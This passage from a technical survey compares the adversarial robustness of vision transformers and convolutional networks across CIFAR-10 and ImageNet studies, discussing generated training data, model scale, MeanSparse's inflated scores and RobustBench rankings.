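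| Best plain ViT-B | TRADES | 22 | 50.8 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially pretrained | Standard | 36 | 39.3 |

Under this protocol, a convolutional network had the best Borda score on all six datasets. Under the two protocols that need less compute, networks adversarially pretrained on ImageNet ranked first. One of these, a DeiT-S, ranked first when only the classifier was trained, but its average accuracy was just 30.4%.

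The study also describes hybrids as the most consistent family. Its measure of consistency is the average absolute correlation between a family's rankings on different tests, calculated separately for each dataset. Hybrids scored 0.87, attention-based networks 0.82 and CNNs 0.74. Hybrids that did well on one test therefore tended to do well on the others, but each hybrid's accuracy could still vary from test to test. There were also few hybrids, ranging from very small to large networks, and the resulting differences in quality can produce high correlations by themselves.

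The attacks may have been weaker than standard AutoAttack. According to the study's appendix, the evaluation cycled through the perturbations from one image to the next. If each image faced only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, the reported accuracies are too high, though this should affect the ranking less.

### Why the two rankings differ

The two studies tested different sets of CNNs. Liu, Tang and colleagues tested ResNets and other older designs, while the best CNNs in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* are ConvNeXts. In both studies, ResNet-50 did poorly and CoAtNet came second.

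The scores also differ because clean and corrupted images make up two fifths of the Borda score but do not count towards worst-case accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 study, ResNet beat PVTv2 on clean images, on corrupted images and under ℓ∞ attacks, so a Borda count between these two would favour ResNet by three to two. The five results average 53.0% for PVTv2, 52.3% for WideResNet and 51.8% for ViT. The transformers lead by a large margin only under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

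Pretraining is another likely cause. All the CIFAR-10 models started from random weights. In the ImageNet experiments by Singh and colleagues, starting from normally trained weights greatly improved ConvNeXt-T's robustness to ℓ2 attacks but did not improve ViT-S's. The fine-tuning study shows a similar pattern with TRADES, where pretraining on ImageNet-22k instead of the standard ImageNet raised ConvNeXt-B's average accuracy from 54.7% to 66.0% but lowered ViT-B's from 41.7% to 30.7%.

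TRADES also helped CNNs and hybrids more than attention-based networks. It added 12.7 points to the leading ConvNeXt-B and 4.3 to Swin-B, which had the highest average accuracy of all 40 networks under standard adversarial training. The study suggests that TRADES counteracts a tendency of CNNs to overfit local patterns. Its experiments fixed β at 1 and used the same label-based attack for both losses, so this version of TRADES is milder than the original, which used β = 6. TRADES alone can't explain the reversal, because transformers still led on CIFAR-10 when trained with it.

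The small datasets may favour networks with built-in assumptions about images. The flower dataset has 1,020 training images, ten per class. The stated batch size is 1,042, so each epoch allows about one weight update, and the longest protocol allows about 50 in total. Plain ViTs usually need long training, and they did much worse here than Swin, which processes images at several resolutions. But the study includes no large dataset, so it can't separate the effect of little data from that of few updates.

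The six wins in fine-tuning are weaker evidence for convolution itself than they appear, because ConvNeXt-B was tested with seven kinds of pretraining and Swin-B with only one. When both had been trained on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet, their Borda scores were nearly equal with either loss (2,001 and 1,990 with TRADES, 1,799 and 1,792 without it), and Swin-B had the higher average accuracy in both cases.

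## Larger models and more data, 2024 to 2026

The adversarially trained models compared so far had at most about 200 million parameters, and most were trained on ImageNet or smaller datasets. Two groups have since used far more images, one working on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet. Both reported that plain ViTs overtook the best convolutional networks.

### Generated images on CIFAR-10

WideResNets, which are ResNets with more channels in each layer, have long been the most robust networks on CIFAR-10. On the RobustBench list for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, the highest-ranked transformer is Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT-L12, in 44th place with 57.58% robust accuracy. All 43 entries above it use some form of ResNet.

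Much of the WideResNets' progress came from extra training images. The table shows four published training runs of one architecture, WideResNet-70-16 (70 layers, 16 times the usual number of channels, 267 million parameters).

| Year | Images added to CIFAR-10's own 50,000 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | 88.54 | 64.20 |
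| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | 50 million generated by a better model | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Robust accuracy rose by 13.5 points with no change to the architecture. Training recipes also improved over these years, so the generated images probably don't explain the whole gain. The 2023 network did better than its predecessor with half as many images, which suggests that image quality matters too.

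The generated images come from diffusion models, networks that turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. Researchers train the diffusion model on CIFAR-10's own training images, and RobustBench does not count its output as extra data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adding more generated images, up to 50 million, is still important on CIFAR-10. Using the diffusion model's internal features as a second training signal gave further gains on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

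### ViTs against WideResNets

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained ViTs on the same 50 million generated images as the 2023 WideResNet. The ViTs split each 32×32 image into 2×2-pixel patches, giving 256 tokens. Training used TRADES with ten attack steps and four generated images for every real one.

The table compares their results with those of the leading WideResNets. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255. RaWideResNet is a WideResNet that Peng and colleagues modified for robustness, and its robust accuracy of 71.07% was the record that Wu and colleagues set out to beat.

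| Model | Parameters | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 50M | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 50M | 2,000 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85M | 50M | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 50M | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85M | 50M | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | More than 302M | 300M | 10,000 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
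| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 50M | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The paper's headline result is that ViT-L/2 beat RaWideResNet by 3.9 points, 74.97% against 71.07% (the main results table gives 74.94% for ViT-L/2). But ViT-L/2 trained five times as long. It led by 1.1 points after 2,000 epochs, and the longer training added the other 2.8.

An epoch here must mean 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, rather than all 50 million. At the reported speed of 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second, 10,000 passes through 50 million images would take almost five years. With the smaller epoch, 10,000 epochs take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. ViT-L/2 then sees each generated image about eight times, compared with less than twice in 2,000 epochs.

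The closest match in training length and data is between ViT-B/2 and WideResNet-70-16 after 2,000 epochs, with robust accuracy of 71.31% and 70.69%. The 0.6-point gap is only slightly larger than the sampling error of about 0.45 points. ViT-B/2's result also varied between 70.5% and 71.3% when Wu and colleagues changed two training settings, and they appear to have chosen the TRADES weight β by accuracy on the test images. With β = 5, which worked best for the WideResNet, ViT-B/2 reached 70.98%. The two networks are therefore about equally robust, but the ViT has a third of the parameters, needs 56% of the computation per image and is 1.1 points more accurate on clean images.

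Results on CIFAR-100 were just as close. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 reached 42.74% and WideResNet-70-16 reached 42.67%. After training against ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 scored 85.40% and WideResNet-70-16 scored 84.86%.

Better evidence for the ViT comes from a comparison with WideResNet-94-16, which took first place on RobustBench while Wu and colleagues were finishing their experiments. WideResNet-94-16 also trained for 10,000 epochs, with six times as many generated images from a better diffusion model. ViT-L/2 was still 1.3 points more robust and 2.1 points more accurate on clean images. Different groups trained the two networks with different recipes, so the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Wu and colleagues also didn't include a ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt, which has no attention, had beaten ResNets by a wide margin on ImageNet, so a lead over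 WideResNets is weak evidence about the effect of attention.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a study of WideResNets on CIFAR-10 in which robustness also rose with model size and data but levelled off near 90%. One reason for the limit is that some attacked images also fool people, so a classifier can't be expected to give them their original labels.

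### The optimizer and the share of generated images

Wu and colleagues replaced SGD, the usual optimizer for WideResNets, with a newer one called Lion. To check whether Lion explained the ViTs' success, they swapped the optimizers:

| Network | SGD | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31 | 67.42 |
| ViT-B/2 | Failed | 71.31 |

The WideResNet gained only 0.1 points, after Wu and colleagues halved Lion's learning rate and doubled the weight decay to keep training stable. They tested only this small WideResNet, with 36 million parameters, because the larger one required too much compute. ViT-B/2 reached 75.06% clean accuracy with SGD, but they did not report its robust accuracy, and the run used a learning rate chosen for WideResNets. Mo and colleagues had successfully trained pretrained ViTs on CIFAR-10 with SGD, so ViT-B/2's failure probably depends on the settings and the random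 starting weights.

Generated images mattered much more. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and generated images and tested it with 40-step PGD. Robust accuracy was 56.9% with real images alone, 71.3% with equal shares, 73.8% with 90% generated images and 73.6% with generated images alone. They argue that ViTs need a larger generated share than WideResNets, for which 80% had been best. But the ViT scored 73.5% at an 80% share, and the 0.3-point difference is too small to support this claim.

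The 17-point gain fits Wu and colleagues' view that ViTs had done badly on CIFAR-10 because they overfitted its few images. Mo and colleagues had blamed underfitting. Both explanations can be true, because Mo and colleagues trained for 40 epochs and Wu and colleagues for at least 1,000.

### Two scores for one WideResNet

A modified WideResNet-94-16 appears in the literature with robust accuracies of both 75.28% and 73.10%. The modification comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which inserts an extra operation before every activation function of a network that has finished adversarial training. If a channel has mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set, the operation blocks small variations around the mean:

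x becomes μ if |x − μ| ≤ ασ, and stays unchanged otherwise.

With μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and α = 0.2, every value between 0.3 and 0.7 becomes 0.5. A perturbation that moves a value from 0.45 to 0.55 has no effect. But the operation's slope is also zero in this range, which can cause gradient masking.

The higher score, 75.28%, comes from standard AutoAttack. RobustBench also lists a result from an adapted attack, which runs adaptive-step PGD and replaces the blocking operation with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. This attack lowered robust accuracy to 73.10%, which is therefore the better estimate, and RobustBench uses it to rank the model. The unmodified network scores 73.71%, so there is no evidence that the operation made it more robust.

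MeanSparse followed the same pattern on CIFAR-100. WideResNet-70-16 scores 42.66% on RobustBench without MeanSparse. With it, the model scores 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack.

### A billion parameters on ImageNet

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, adversarially trained ViTs with up to 1.01 billion parameters, about five times as many as the previous leading models on ImageNet. They reduced the computation required by training in two stages. The long first stage used small images, usually 112×112 pixels, and an attack of one or two steps. The short second stage used images of the normal 224×224 pixels and a three-step attack.

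A 112-pixel image contains 49 patches instead of 196, which reduces the computation by about three quarters. For ViT-B, starting with small images lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, accuracy was 39.3%.

The largest datasets were LAION-400M and DataComp-1B, with 400 million and about 1.3 billion images from the web. These images have captions but no class labels, so the ViT learns to match images with captions. A separate text network, whose weights stay fixed, turns the caption of image i into a vector tᵢ of length one, and the ViT turns the attacked image into a vector vᵢ of length one. For n pairs, the loss is

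L = −(1/2n) Σᵢ [ log( exp(tᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(tᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ) ],

where τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is low when each caption matches its own image best and each image its own caption. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.5 to its own caption and 0.3 to the only other one. With τ = 0.1, the correct caption gets a probability of 88%. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.40 and 0.45, the probability falls to 38%.

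Wang and colleagues increased model size, data and training length in steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at 4/255.

| Model | Data besides ImageNet | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | None | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | None | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
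| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L, longer training | ImageNet-21k | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H, longer training | ImageNet-21k | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L, longer training | LAION-400M | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H, longer training | DataComp-1B | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-H took more than three times as much compute as ViT-L and was only 0.2 points more robust. With ImageNet-21k and longer training, it was 2.2 points more robust. The extra data also helped without longer training. ViT-L gained 1.4 points from ImageNet-21k even though it processed no more images in total, counting repeats. Singh and colleagues had found no benefit from ImageNet-21k, but they used it only for normal pretraining, while Wang and colleagues used it in adversarial training.

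The largest model, ViT-g, was trained on DataComp-1B, with a brief final stage on 336-pixel images. Its accuracy was 71.0% under AutoAttack and 83.9% on clean images, compared with 59.6% and 78.9% for the previous best, the Swin-L from ARES-Bench. ViT-g also reached 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks, though it was trained on neither. It used about 12 times as much computation as Swin-L, and Wang and colleagues estimate that ordinary training at full resolution would have needed about 250 times as much. The 11.4-point gain under AutoAttack comes from scale, so it isn't evidence that a ViT is better than a Swin of the same size trained on the same data.

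### ViT and ConvNeXt at two scales

Wang and colleagues also trained ConvNeXts with their two-stage recipe. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was:

| Training data | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, base-size models | 52.5 | 54.2 |
| ImageNet and LAION-400M, large models | 62.2 | 58.5 |

ConvNeXt led ViT by 1.7 points at the smaller scale and trailed it by 3.7 at the larger one. This is the most direct evidence that ViTs benefit more from scale under adversarial training, but model size and data increased together, so either could have caused the reversal. The larger models also weren't matched in size, since ViT-L has about 300 million parameters, about 50% more than ConvNeXt-L.

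The small images in the first stage may also put ConvNeXt at a disadvantage. ConvNeXt reduces the resolution 32-fold, so a 112-pixel image ends up on a grid of about 3×3 positions, smaller than the network's 7×7 filters. A ViT keeps a 7×7 grid throughout. Wang and colleagues left out Swin for a similar reason, as its attention windows were larger than its last grid. Training ViT-L and ConvNeXt-L on LAION-400M at full resolution, with equal computation, would show how much of the reversal comes from the recipe.

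### The RobustBench order on ImageNet

RobustBench does not include the ViTs of Wu and colleagues or those of Wang and colleagues. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024 and that 29 of its 30 ImageNet models used no additional training data. The table below therefore mostly compares models trained on ImageNet alone. It shows the highest entry for each architecture and size, in the order of the list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software.

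| Rank | Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L | 197M | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | 198M | 78.02 | 58.48 |
| 8 | Swin-B | 88M | 76.16 | 56.16 |
| 9 | ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 89M | 75.90 | 56.14 |
| 12 | ViT-B, convolutional stem | 87M | 76.30 | 54.66 |
| 17 | RaWideResNet-101-2 | 104M | 73.44 | 48.94 |
| 19 | XCiT-L12 | 104M | 73.76 | 47.60 |

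Swin and ConvNeXt are tied at the base size and ahead of ViT-B, as in earlier comparisons. At the large size, Swin leads ConvNeXt by about one point, which is not much more than the sampling error. The leading Swin-L had extra pretraining on partly masked images. The ARES-Bench Swin-L, trained without it by the same group as ConvNeXt-L, scored 59.56%, so Swin's lead doesn't depend on that pretraining.

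The list includes no plain ViT larger than ViT-B, so it can't show whether a ViT the size of Swin-L would match Swin-L without more data. Wang and colleagues reported a small gain from ViT-L to ViT-H on ImageNet, which gives some reason to doubt that it would.

MeanSparse affects the order here too. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy alone and puts a Swin-L with MeanSparse first, at 62.12%. RobustBench ranks that model third, behind the same Swin-L without MeanSparse, because its best known robust accuracy is 58.92%.

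### More data without adversarial training

Zimmerli and colleagues studied the role of training data in 36 public models, including ViTs, Swins, ConvNeXts and ResNets, whose datasets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six kinds of black-box test: random perturbations, two types of geometric mask drawn over the image, pasted objects, common corruptions, and drawings or other renditions. None of these tests limits the size of the change or uses the model's gradients. The attack success rate is the share of images that the model originally classified correctly but then gets wrong under the test.

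Across the models, the average success rate in percent followed

ASR = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images).

The formula gives a rate of about 36% for a model trained on ImageNet and 23% for one trained on 22 billion images. The rate fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. These two estimates partly reflect the same effect, because models with more parameters also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59).

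The choice of images and the training method also mattered. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained without labels on a curated set of images, and the attack success rate against it was 10.3%. Some models trained on about 155 times as much data from the web came close but did not beat it. The rate for a Swin trained on ImageNet-21k was 16.8%, lower than for many models trained on far more data.

These results concern unusual and partly covered images. Zimmerli and colleagues did not run PGD or AutoAttack. In the earlier experiments, undefended models of every architecture failed almost completely at 4/255. The modest gain that Zimmerli and colleagues found from more data therefore doesn't conflict with the large gains of Wang and colleagues, who combined more data with adversarial training.

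### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel measured the clean accuracy that 186 models on RobustBench give up as

Δ = (clean accuracy of the robust model) − (clean accuracy of a normally trained reference).

The 30 ImageNet models had an average clean accuracy of 73.1%. The size of the gap depends on the reference:

| Reference | All 30 models | Ten most robust models |
|---|---|---|
| Best normally trained model (91.0%) | −17.9 | −13.1 |
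| Median normally trained model (about 82.5%) | −9.5 | −4.6 |
| Normally trained model of the same architecture | −8.5 | – |

The reference model with the same architecture is the most useful for estimating how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. CoCa, which achieved the 91.0%, is much larger and was trained on far more data, so the gap to it also includes the effects of size and data. Even the architecture-matched figure is approximate, because Bunzel took the reference accuracies from published sources with different training recipes and matched modified networks to the nearest standard design. One robust model exceeded its reference by 0.4 points, which suggests that some references are too low.

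Bunzel does not report the loss of clean accuracy separately for each architecture family. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S each lost about ten points, so neither family had a clear advantage. The average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, partly because researchers moved from ResNets to larger and newer networks. Wang and colleagues' ViT-g reaches 83.9% on clean images, which is higher than Bunzel's median reference. They do not report results for a ViT-g trained normally on the same data, so its loss of clean accuracy is unknown.
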